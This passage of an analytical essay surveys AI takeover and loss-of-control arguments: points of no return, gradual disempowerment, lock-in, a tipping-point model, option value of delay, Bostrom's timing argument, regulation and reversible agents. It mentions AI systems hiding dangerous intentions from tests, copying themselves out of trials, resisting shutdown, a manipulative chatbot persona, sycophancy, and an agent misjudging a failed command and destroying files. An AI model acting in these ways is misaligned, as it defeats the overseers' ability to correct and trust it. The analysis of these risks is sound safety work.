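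Events won't easily show which forecasts of AI takeover are right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of takeover within a year and another gives 0.1%. If the year passes safely, the first forecaster assigned that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.999, so the result favours the second by a factor of only $0.999 / 0.90 = 1.11$. If there is a takeover, probably nobody will be able to compare the forecasts.

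Forecasts of less extreme events are easier to check. By November 2027 it should be clear whether superintelligence has arrived. Christiano put the chance of its arriving by then at one in three if companies didn't slow down. If they don't slow down and it hasn't arrived, that outcome would be about 1.5 times as likely under a sceptic's forecast of 2% as under Christiano's.

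## Is the point of no return sharp or gradual?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose the ability to correct AI systems at a single moment. Other writers expect that ability to decline over years, perhaps without any system trying to seize power. The two groups disagree about when the *point of no return* comes, the moment after which no available action can restore the ability.

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the point of no return could come years before a takeover, on the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their influence over it. In one of his examples, a developer keeps a superhuman system contained, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to release their own. In another, weaker AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In a third, persuasion tools make public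 debate so tribal that no government takes the danger seriously, even though AI can do little else. In the last two cases, people could still switch the systems off but can't agree to. Kokotajlo adds that influence may fade over several years, and may already be fading.

### Damage that builds up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms from AI wear down society's resilience until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

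She illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices give criminals a way into important networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information don't cooperate with the emergency response. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society without this earlier damage might have survived the same attack.

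Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This explains how damage would travel, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild, which Bostrom asks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain. Connections also let unaffected regions send help. Her argument is stronger as an account of how a society loses its ability to absorb the next shock.

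### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems need people to function. If AI replaces people in all three, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, even without a collapse or an AI system that wants power.

Wages connect what firms produce with what people want. Workers in the United States have received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does the spending that leads firms to make things people need. This can happen without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to a faster rival, and young people stop training for work they expect AI to take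 over.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than they are now but have little say in what the economy does. In the absolute kind, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. The early stages could look like success because output would be growing.

Culture has had a natural limit on harm because ideas need people to hold them and pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology alive without human followers. They could also produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative personality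 called Sydney. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments funded mainly by oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If it instead got 80% from a few companies that ran AI systems, and used AI systems for policing, it could ignore the strike. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft new laws and interpret existing ones.

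The three systems may not reliably correct each other. Governments regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence works in both directions, as when the tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one system can also weaken another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty but makes its citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them.

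### Would people respond in time?

An online post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, objects to the argument step by step. People who earn no wages may still own the machines and receive income from them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. AI may produce most of the culture, but people with money will choose what to consume, and they can see that those who fall for addictive content do badly. The post accepts that most citizens could lose influence over the state, but doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs if their AI systems were honest and well aligned. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to stop. Its rough guess is that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

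This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but most people, such as workers without shares, would be little better off if a few owners kept theirs. Defenders of the original argument also reply that most AI systems will serve companies and ministries, not individuals. An organisation can pursue growth or its own survival in ways that harm everyone in it, so a system that served it faithfully could still do harm.

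A commenter in the discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* claims that gradual disempowerment is exactly the problem that corrigibility would solve. Corrigible systems would keep shutdown possible for longer, but someone with the authority to shut them down would still have to want to do it.

In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group pay too little attention to resistance, because their scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows them down. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have more recently gone on strike for rules about AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the European Union, China and the United States, which makes a loss of human influence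 everywhere at once less likely.

Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, so his history doesn't show that resistance succeeds. He also expects employees and investors who depend on AI to defend it. He thinks the sudden break may come from people's reactions to what they expect AI to become, as in a bank run, where a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. Such a reaction could restore human influence, or it could start a conflict that destroys the institutions people need to correct AI.

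The post's most important claim is that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI. This holds only if the problem becomes obvious before people lose the ability to respond. The post describes an unfavourable case in which about 20 leading companies compete, and customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger. The people who object use AI less and so fall behind. By the time the evidence is overwhelming, few influential people want to hear it.

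### Lock-in

*Lock-in* is a process that makes a choice hard to reverse. Jedlička's example is the width of railway tracks. British railway companies fought over it until Parliament settled the matter with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty widths, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make the British one standard there too. The winning width didn't have to be the best, but once companies had built their lines and trains to fit it, changing became expensive.

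A change can be expensive and still be possible. In 1886, railway companies in the American South moved the rails on thousands of miles of track in about two days. They could do this so quickly because they had agreed on a date and prepared for it. Similarly, a city whose services all run on one company's AI model can switch if it plans well and has an alternative.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries about *value lock-in*, in which one set of values comes to dominate the world for an extremely long time. He compares the present to molten glass, which people can shape only until it sets. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in the same year that AI could remove most of the ordinary causes of political change, such as rulers dying, their successors having other ideas, and officials reinterpreting the rules. An AI system could keep an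 exact record of the instructions of an institution's founders and check every copy of itself against that record, so the institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years.

Lock-in of this kind could happen even with reliable, obedient AI. The system would follow its instructions, and its operators could correct its mistakes, but everyone else would have lost the ability to change what counted as a mistake. The argument holds only if no rival or natural disaster intervenes for a very long time, which is hard to establish. If it is right, lock-in could happen slowly, through many small decisions about who controls the systems, or within days, through a coup.

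### Losing control by degrees

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reject the idea that people either have control or have lost it. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. To have it, a person or group must be able to:

- set goals and change them later;
- notice what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision;
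- muster enough resources to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- keep the parts of the organisation working towards compatible goals.

Each ability can fail partly or completely. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone can put their goals out of reach.

How much control people have depends on who they are and on the level of decision. The council that dismissed its caseworkers, for example, has lost control over individual decisions but can still cancel the housing agent's contract and hire new staff. As long as people keep control at the higher level, they can rebuild it at the lower one. The claimants have had less control all along, since they can only complain. Chin and colleagues mention a proposal by Stix and others to describe loss of control by its severity and by its persistence, which determines whether people can recover.

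This account fits today's incidents better than a single dividing line does. OpenAI lost control of some of its agents in July 2026 and regained it within weeks, but that doesn't show that every partial loss of control can be reversed. Barrett and colleagues describe how gradual damage to a system of controls can eventually lead to a loss of control. Whether people can reverse the damage may depend on how far it has gone.

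### A slow cause with a sharp threshold

A simple model shows how steadily growing pressure can cause a sudden loss. It is an illustration, since nobody has measured its quantities for AI. Ecologists use an equation of nearly the same form to model phosphorus build-up in lakes.

Let $C$ stand for a society's capacity to correct AI systems, and $b$ for the pressure that erodes it, such as the money an organisation saves by dismissing experienced staff or abandoning its older software. The capacity changes at the rate

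$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{C^2}{1+C^2} - bC$$

The first term is rebuilding, which is tiny when $C$ is small because it takes skilled people to train others and working institutions to repair broken ones. It grows quickly as $C$ rises, then levels off. The second term is erosion, which increases with both the pressure and the amount there is to lose.

$C$ holds steady where the two terms are equal. That happens at $C = 0$ and at

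$$C = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4b^2}}{2b}$$

At $b = 0.4$, the formula gives 2 and 0.5. The capacity settles at 2 if it starts above 0.5 and falls to 0 if it starts below.

| Pressure, $b$ | Level at which $C$ settles | Dividing line | Sudden loss that would be too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.45 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 0.48 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
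| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

As the pressure rises from 0.4 to 0.5, $C$ falls from 2 to 1, a serious decline but not a collapse. Beyond 0.5, $C$ can no longer settle at any level above 0, so it falls to 0. The value 0.5 is therefore a *tipping point*, the level of a slowly changing pressure beyond which a system moves to a different stable state.

The last column corresponds to Kasirzadeh's account of weakened resilience. At a pressure of 0.4, a crisis that suddenly removes 1 unit of capacity lowers $C$ to 1, and $C$ then recovers. At 0.48, the same crisis lowers $C$ from 1.33 to 0.33, far below the dividing line, and $C$ never recovers. A society could therefore collapse before the pressure reached the tipping point.

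### The tipping point comes before the point of no return

Suppose the pressure jumps from 0.4 to 0.52 and stays there. The capacity $C$ starts to fall, but people can still save it if they reduce the pressure soon enough. If they bring the pressure back to 0.4 when $C$ is 0.8, rebuilding runs at 0.39 and erosion at 0.32, so $C$ rises and returns to 2. If they wait until $C$ is 0.45, rebuilding has fallen to 0.17 and erosion is 0.18, so $C$ keeps falling even though the pressure is back at its original level.

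The point of no return depends on how far people can still reduce the pressure. If they can bring it down to 0.3, the point of no return is at $C = 0.33$. If they can only bring it down to 0.4, the point is at $C = 0.5$, and if only to 0.45, the point is at $C = 0.63$. If they can't get it below 0.5, the point of no return is the same as the tipping point.

There is less time to act than these levels suggest. With the pressure at 0.52, $C$ takes about 34 units of time to fall from 2 to 0.5. For roughly half of that time it is between 1.2 and 0.8, where rebuilding and erosion almost cancel out, and an observer could mistake this slow stretch for a new stable level. After that the fall speeds up, so people who can cut the pressure to 0.2 instead of 0.4 have only about 4 more units of time to do it.

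The model's behaviour depends heavily on the assumption that rebuilding needs existing capacity. Suppose outside help adds a constant 0.05 to the rate of rebuilding, about a twentieth of the first term's maximum. Once the pressure is back at 0.4, the low valley no longer exists, and $C$ recovers from any level, even 0, though slowly. The hospital that borrows staff from its neighbours gets this kind of help, as long as they haven't all handed their bookings to AI too. For a whole society, the help might come from countries that adopted AI later or differently, which is why Jedlička's point about regional differences matters here.

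The model also treats the pressure as something people don't influence. If Jedlička is right, a visible fall in $C$ would provoke protests, strikes and new laws, and these would push $b$ down without anyone planning it. The threshold would still exist, but fewer societies would reach it. The opposite is also possible, since people who depend on a system may press harder to keep it as the alternatives disappear.

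### Why the moment may be hard to locate

If AI systems approach a decisive strategic advantage gradually, as Carlsmith thinks they might, a regulator would struggle to say where the danger begins. Suppose takeover attempts by five successive generations of AI would succeed with probabilities of 2%, 5%, 12%, 25% and 45%. A government with a 10% limit would have to stop the third generation, while one with a 50% limit would allow all five. If testers can estimate these probabilities only to within a factor of two, the third generation's chance of success could be anywhere from 6% to 24%, and they can't tell whether it exceeds the 10% limit.

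Such a limit is still useful, but crossing it is not a point of no return. If each generation has a 5% chance of making an attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 4.4%, and about half of that comes from the last generation. A government that withdraws the last generation in time therefore removes about half the risk. Only a successful attempt would be irreversible, and that could happen by bad luck in the second generation or never happen.

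Some writers distinguish a hard point of no return, when AI systems can prevent people from switching them off, from a soft one, when people no longer want to switch them off because their economies, armies or relationships depend on the systems. They expect the soft point to come first and think it would be about as hard to reverse as the hard one.

But people change their minds, as OpenAI did over whether to retire GPT-4o. An economic crisis could put a government hostile to AI in power, and leaders who have dismissed a danger can change course after a disaster. So a lack of will today is weak evidence that nobody will act later. Defenders of the soft point answer that they mean a state in which companies and AI systems have captured every institution that could form an independent opinion and act on it, not an ordinary change of opinion.

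The two readings require different evidence. A poll showing that voters like their AI systems is weak evidence about whether the loss is permanent. It matters more whether a government that wanted to switch a system off could still find staff who knew how to, courts that would uphold the order and a way to run hospitals in the meantime. A renewed will to correct the system can still succeed if these remain, but it may come too late if they decayed while will was low. In the model, will comes back too late when people reduce the pressure only after $C$ has fallen below the dividing line.

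People may also recognise the point only afterwards. Canada's government stopped commercial fishing for northern cod in July 1992, after decades of heavy catches, and planned to reopen the fishery in two years. It formally ended the ban in 2024. Scientists still disagree about how far overfishing, cold water and predation by seals delayed the recovery, so it is hard to name the last year in which a smaller catch would have saved the fishery.

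The question is harder for AI because it concerns what people could have done. Saying that a society passed the point in a given year means that every response available after that year would have failed, and nobody can rerun history to check. There may be no single year, since stopping a system by court order might become impossible in one year and replacing it with human staff three years later, while a war or a collapse in demand could still remove it after that. In Kokotajlo's example of persuasion tools, the people who would have to notice the loss are also losing their judgement.

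### Early warnings in lakes and climates

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that a system is approaching a tipping point. The best-known sign is that the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. In the model, a small disturbance to $C$ takes about 3 units of time to halve when the pressure is 0.4, 5 units at 0.48 and 22 at 0.499. A system that recovers slowly also wanders further from its usual level, and each measurement is more like the one before, so researchers look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the correlation between successive measurements).

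Controlled experiments have shown the effect. Lei Dai and colleagues reported in 2012 that yeast populations fluctuated more widely and more slowly as the researchers pushed them towards collapse. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues experimented on a whole lake, gradually adding large predatory fish over three years and monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. They reported in 2011 that warning signs appeared more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing.

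A later lake experiment comes closer to testing whether a warning helps. Michael Pace and colleagues (2017) gradually fertilised a lake, which encourages algal blooms, and decided in advance which changes in the statistics would make them stop. When those changes appeared, they stopped, and the algae soon declined. Another lake, which they kept fertilising, had a large bloom. The warning worked because the researchers controlled the fertiliser and had already committed to stopping.

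The evidence for warning signs before past climate shifts is mixed. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues (2008) found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt shifts in the distant past. But Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen (2010) found no such warning before the sudden warmings recorded in Greenland's ice, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably triggered them. A shock can push a system over the dividing line while the pressure is still below the tipping point, as the model's last column shows, so gradual signs may never appear.

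It is harder to predict when a system will collapse than to detect that it is nearing collapse. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used statistical warning signs to estimate that the Atlantic's main system of currents would collapse around the middle of this century if greenhouse gas emissions continued. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the method depends on assumptions and incomplete historical data, and that reasonable alternatives could move the date by thousands of years.

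The successful experiments were possible because the researchers knew what to measure, measured it often, and raised the pressure slowly enough for the effects to show in the statistics. Nobody has an agreed measure of a society's ability to correct AI, let alone decades of readings, and the pressure can change greatly within a year. The researchers also had other lakes for comparison, and we have no second world to compare with ours. People, unlike fish and algae, also react to forecasts. A published warning might lead governments to act, or companies to hurry before new rules arrive.

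Kasirzadeh lists early warning signals among the open questions for her hypothesis, and says researchers would first need models of how the feedbacks interact, tested against history and experiments. Kulveit and colleagues also treat tipping points as a research question. They propose measures such as AI's share of the economy, the proportion of popular culture that AI produces and the complexity of legislation. These would mostly show how much AI has replaced people, and would be less useful for measuring how quickly people could recover from a failure, the equivalent of what the lake researchers measured.

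An organisation could measure its own recovery. A hospital, for example, could temporarily switch off its booking agent every three months and time how long staff took to reach their normal pace without it. Suppose that over a year this took 2, 3, 5 and then 9 hours, while the agent worked perfectly. Four readings would be too few to predict a tipping point, and the slowdown might have a harmless cause, such as a new building. But the hospital would know that its fallback was getting worse while it still had staff who could repair it.

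## How should decisions differ when an error cannot be undone?

Nobody can say exactly when people would lose the ability to correct an AI system, so developers and governments have to decide whether to take risky steps without knowing which ones are permanent. Economists have studied this kind of choice since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States, and Claude Henry in France, showed that people should be slower to take an irreversible step if waiting will teach them something.

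### The value of waiting to learn

The early examples were about land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. It proves that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages choose the permanent option too often, even if they don't mind risk. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version of the problem. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner learns the land's true value at the start of the second period.

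The same reasoning applies to a company that can release an AI system now or in a year. In this example, with invented numbers, the company gains 10 in the first year if it releases the system now. After that, it gains 100 if the system is safe, which has a probability of 0.9, and loses 1,200 if it isn't. By the end of the first year, the company will know whether the system is safe.

If the company can withdraw the system after a year without loss, it should release now:

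$$\text{release now: } 10 + 0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 0 = 100 \qquad \text{wait: } 0.9 \times 100 = 90$$

If it can't withdraw the system, it should wait:

$$\text{release now: } 10 + 0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 1200 = -20 \qquad \text{wait: } 90$$

The system and the odds are the same in both cases. If a year of waiting taught the company nothing, it would face the same gamble later, worth $90 - 120 = -30$, and its best choice would be never to release, worth 0. The gap between 90 and 0 is the option value of keeping the decision open. In Fisher's terms, where $B$ is the benefit of each choice in the second period,

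$$\text{option value} = E[\max(B_{\text{release}}, B_{\text{hold}})] - \max(E[B_{\text{release}}], E[B_{\text{hold}}])$$

The value of being able to learn before making an irreversible decision is never negative, because people can ignore what they learn. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists three ingredients for this value in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for delay holds more widely than economists had thought, but can fail for people who are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

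Real withdrawals sometimes fail. If the company could withdraw an unsafe system only with probability $w$, releasing now would be worth $100 - 120(1-w)$. That beats waiting only if $w$ is above 11/12, or about 92%. A company that plans to rely on withdrawal therefore needs good evidence that it will work.

Tests can miss dangerous systems. Suppose every safe system passes the company's test and a dangerous one fails it with probability $d$. Waiting and then releasing only a system that passes is worth $90 - 120(1-d)$, which is 66 if the test catches 80% of dangerous systems and 0 if it catches 25%. If it catches only 5%, as it might if dangerous systems hide their intentions well, the value is −24 and the company should not release at all. Waiting a year helps only if someone can use that time to find out whether the system is dangerous.

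Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. With AI, some of it arrives only through use. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy after the public had the model, for example. A small trial can be a good compromise. If the company gives the system to 1% of its customers for a year, and both the gains and the losses shrink in proportion, the trial is worth

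$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 12 = 88.9$$

The trial is worth nearly as much as waiting and doesn't depend on laboratory tests. But if an unsafe system could copy itself out of the trial, the company would face the full loss of 1,200, and the trial would be worth −29.9.

### When waiting costs too much

In the example, the company loses only the first year's gain of 10 by waiting. Now suppose the system finds early cancers, so that waiting also causes avoidable deaths and illness, a loss of $c$.

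| Extra cost of waiting, $c$ | Release now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 90 |
| 50 | −20 | 40 |
| 110 | −20 | −20 |
| 150 | −20 | −60 |

Waiting stops being the better choice once its other costs exceed 110, because those costs and the lost gain of 10 then add up to more than the expected loss of 120 that the company avoids by waiting ($0.1 \times 1200$). In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) states the general rule that a firm should commit to an investment only when waiting costs more than the information it expects to gain is worth.

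A lower risk, like a higher cost of delay, strengthens the case for releasing now. With no extra cost of delay, releasing now becomes the better choice once the chance that the system is unsafe falls below $10/1200$, or about 0.8%. People who disagree about whether to release a system may therefore agree on the rule and differ only over the probability, the size of the loss or the cost of delay. The company usually supplies all three estimates, and it profits from an early release.

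### Precaution and its cost

Sunstein has turned option value into a rule for governments, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for "paying a premium to freeze the status quo" and stay flexible while new information comes in. He contrasts "act, then learn" with "wait and learn". In climate policy, precaution means cutting emissions before anyone is certain of the damage, while with a new AI system it usually means holding back.

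Governments have accepted weaker versions of the idea. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The term "cost-effective" leaves open how large a premium is reasonable.

The main objection is that delay can cause permanent losses too. Sunstein himself gives the example of a project to drill for oil in Alaska. If the government delays it for five years, people permanently lose the chance to use the oil when they otherwise would have had it. A rule against all irreversible losses would therefore forbid both drilling and not drilling. The OECD adds that the money a policy requires may also be impossible to recover, because people spend it on equipment with only one use.

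The principle still holds if people compare how many options each choice leaves for later. A company that holds back a model's weights can still publish them next year, but it can't take them back once they are published. Delay usually keeps more options open, provided that it ends, but it doesn't help a patient who dies in the meantime.

### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom has made the most ambitious case that delaying superintelligence is harmful. In his earlier work, future generations were the main reason to avoid extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure ageing and most diseases.

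His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is roughly what someone could expect if the death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability $x$, the launch raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{that is, when } x < 0.97$$

The 97% figure comes from a crude choice between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's later models, the launch date can vary, and the risk falls as researchers work on safety. The best delay is short if research goes very quickly, because the system soon becomes safe enough, and also if it goes very slowly, because people die while waiting for little improvement. Moderately slow progress justifies the longest delays, though most of these are still under ten years unless the starting risk is very high. The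 delays become somewhat longer when the models account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives.

Bostrom thinks a pause is most useful after developers have the dangerous system but before they deploy it, because they can then study the system itself instead of its weaker predecessors. He expects very fast progress on safety for weeks or months, then slower gains for about a year. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months to a few years. In a version with tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and carry on working if it fails, instead of fixing a launch date. He says tests help only if those in charge let the results change their decision.

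This plan depends on developers containing such a system and preventing its theft while they study it. Christiano doubts that they could keep it secret for long, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that its behaviour in tests would reveal much. If these doubts are justified, the fast progress Bostrom expects once the system exists might never come.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, or push the work towards secret military programmes and less careful countries. Computing hardware might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly once the pause ends. A temporary halt might also become permanent, and the benefits of AI would then never arrive. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

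The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's argument reckless, and in *Full speed ahead!* he objects above all that it leaves out future generations. By a rough calculation, if superintelligence could prevent every death, a ten-year delay would mean about 620 million deaths. Bostrom earlier estimated that human extinction would put $10^{16}$ lives at stake. On that figure, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by only six millionths of one percentage point. The choice between a launch soon and a very long delay depends almost entirely on whether people who don't yet exist count.

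Bostrom acknowledges the omission in a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he writes that any overall judgement would have to consider other important factors. Häggström thinks such notes let Bostrom disown the conclusion while policymakers take it literally.

Häggström also objects on grounds of consent, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a possible thousand years of life, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The comparison with surgery fails here because a heart patient decides for himself, while an AI company would be deciding for everyone. Bostrom says that old, sick and poor people have reason to want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people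 do. A majority vote wouldn't remove this conflict, because a healthy majority could vote for a delay that a dying minority would not survive.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to learn about a technology's harms works best when people learn about them before they come to depend on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they often learn only afterwards. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built their work and institutions around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

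A fault in an AI system can become too expensive to fix before anyone discovers it. For example, suppose living with a fault in a city's AI system would cost 100. Replacing the system costs 5 in its first year of use, and the cost doubles every year as more services come to depend on it. In the fifth year replacement costs 80 and is still worthwhile. If officials discover the fault in the sixth year, when replacement costs 160, they will keep the faulty system because that costs less.

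Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose errors are cheap to find and correct. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. If the city had kept its old software in working order, so that replacement never cost more than 40, officials could have fixed the fault in any year. They would have paid for that maintenance every year, perhaps without ever needing the old software, and a city looking for savings would be tempted to stop.

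The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. For example, governments phased out leaded petrol after drivers had relied on it for decades. With AI agents, the two stages may come closer together, since companies can release a new model to millions of people in a day.

### Irreversibility in company rules and law

OpenAI considers whether a harm can be remedied when it decides which AI capabilities to track. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that the harm be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion means that people would feel the harm immediately, or that it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the criteria identify risks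 that OpenAI should prepare for in advance.

Three capabilities met all five criteria in that version: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI called the danger from self-improvement "potentially irremediable" because AI could advance too fast for people to track. It put AI that replicates itself and resists shutdown on a lower list for further research, saying its account of how that harm would happen was not yet mature.

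The word "or" makes the last criterion broad. A sudden cyberattack can meet it even if engineers repair all the damage, and a slow loss can meet it if nobody could reverse it. Gradual disempowerment would fit the second description but would probably fail the requirement that a harm be measurable. A company that tracks only harms it can measure is likely to overlook those that build up slowly.

The European Union's AI Act uses the idea of irreversibility more narrowly. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths and serious harm to health, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment, and "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Only the clause on infrastructure requires irreversibility. Providers must report these disruptions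 within two days of learning of them, one of the shortest deadlines, compared with 15 days for most other incidents.

If a provider has to report only irreversible harm, it could honestly hold back a report two days into a power grid failure, because engineers may not yet know whether they can restore the grid. A near miss that people reversed in time may also go unreported, although it could teach regulators how to prevent the next one.

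Duseja's Systemic Irreversibility Baseline attaches a different kind of response to each kind of harm, as Duseja sets out:

| Kind of harm | Response |
|---|---|
| People can restore what the system damaged | Ordinary remedies, such as repair and compensation |
| Irreversible but local, such as one person's ruined reputation | Strict liability, under which the company pays without proof that it was careless |
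| Irreversible across society, such as misinformation that has spread widely | Safeguards in the design before release |
| Job losses from a system that works as intended | Economic policy to help workers through the change |

The safeguards in the third row, the precautionary one, include human oversight that leaves a record, limits on how uncertain a system may be when it decides something, interfaces that make users stop and think, and labels showing where content came from. The separation is useful because a fine can't undo some harms. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and none of the four safeguards would do much about a system that resisted correction or copied itself elsewhere.

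### Agents whose actions people can undo

Researchers have tried to make agents avoid irreversible effects by themselves. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty based on *relative reachability*. The designers list the states the agent's surroundings could be in, and check which ones the agent can still bring about after an action. They compare that with what it could have brought about if it had done nothing. In a simplified form, the penalty is

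$$\frac{\text{states the agent could have reached but now can't}}{\text{all possible states}}$$

Suppose an agent must cross a room with a box in the way, and all 12 possible arrangements are reachable at the start. The shortcut pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again, so only 5 arrangements remain reachable. The penalty is the share of arrangements lost, $7/12$, or about 0.58. If the designers multiply the penalty by 10 and the shortcut saves the agent 2 points, the agent takes the longer route, because the penalty of 5.8 is greater than the saving.

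Choosing what to compare the present with proved difficult. An agent that measures change from the starting state has a reason to stop other people's irreversible acts, for example by snatching food from someone about to eat it. An agent that compares the present with a world in which it never acted may undo its own good work. It could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues addressed both problems by comparing each step with doing nothing at that step. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proposed penalising changes in how well an agent could pursue a range of other goals, which also discourages the agent from gathering power.

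These experiments used small simulated worlds, but an agent that works with email and company databases has no complete list of possible states. The basic penalty is also the same for smashing a vase as for killing a cat.

Commercial developers have mostly relied on human approval. Operator, an agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025, asked users to approve important steps such as placing an order or sending an email. This works if the agent recognises which steps are irreversible and asks about few others. Someone who has to approve 200 actions a day will soon approve them by habit, including any that cannot be undone.

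The agent may also be wrong about what it has done. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. It couldn't restore them because it was still wrong about what was on the disk. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly concludes that the means of recovery should be outside the agent.

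Some methods for undoing a system's actions come from databases. A journal records each operation before the system carries it out. Versioned storage keeps the old copy when somebody changes a file, and corrections go in as new entries without overwriting earlier ones. These methods can't undo a sent email or payment, but a company can hold emails and payments before they go out, which leaves time to catch mistakes.

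A one-day hold is long enough to catch a mistake that the user notices that evening. But OpenAI took nine days to discover what its agents had done at Hugging Face, and a one-day hold would have expired long before then. Longer holds catch more errors but make the agent less useful.

### Promises to stop

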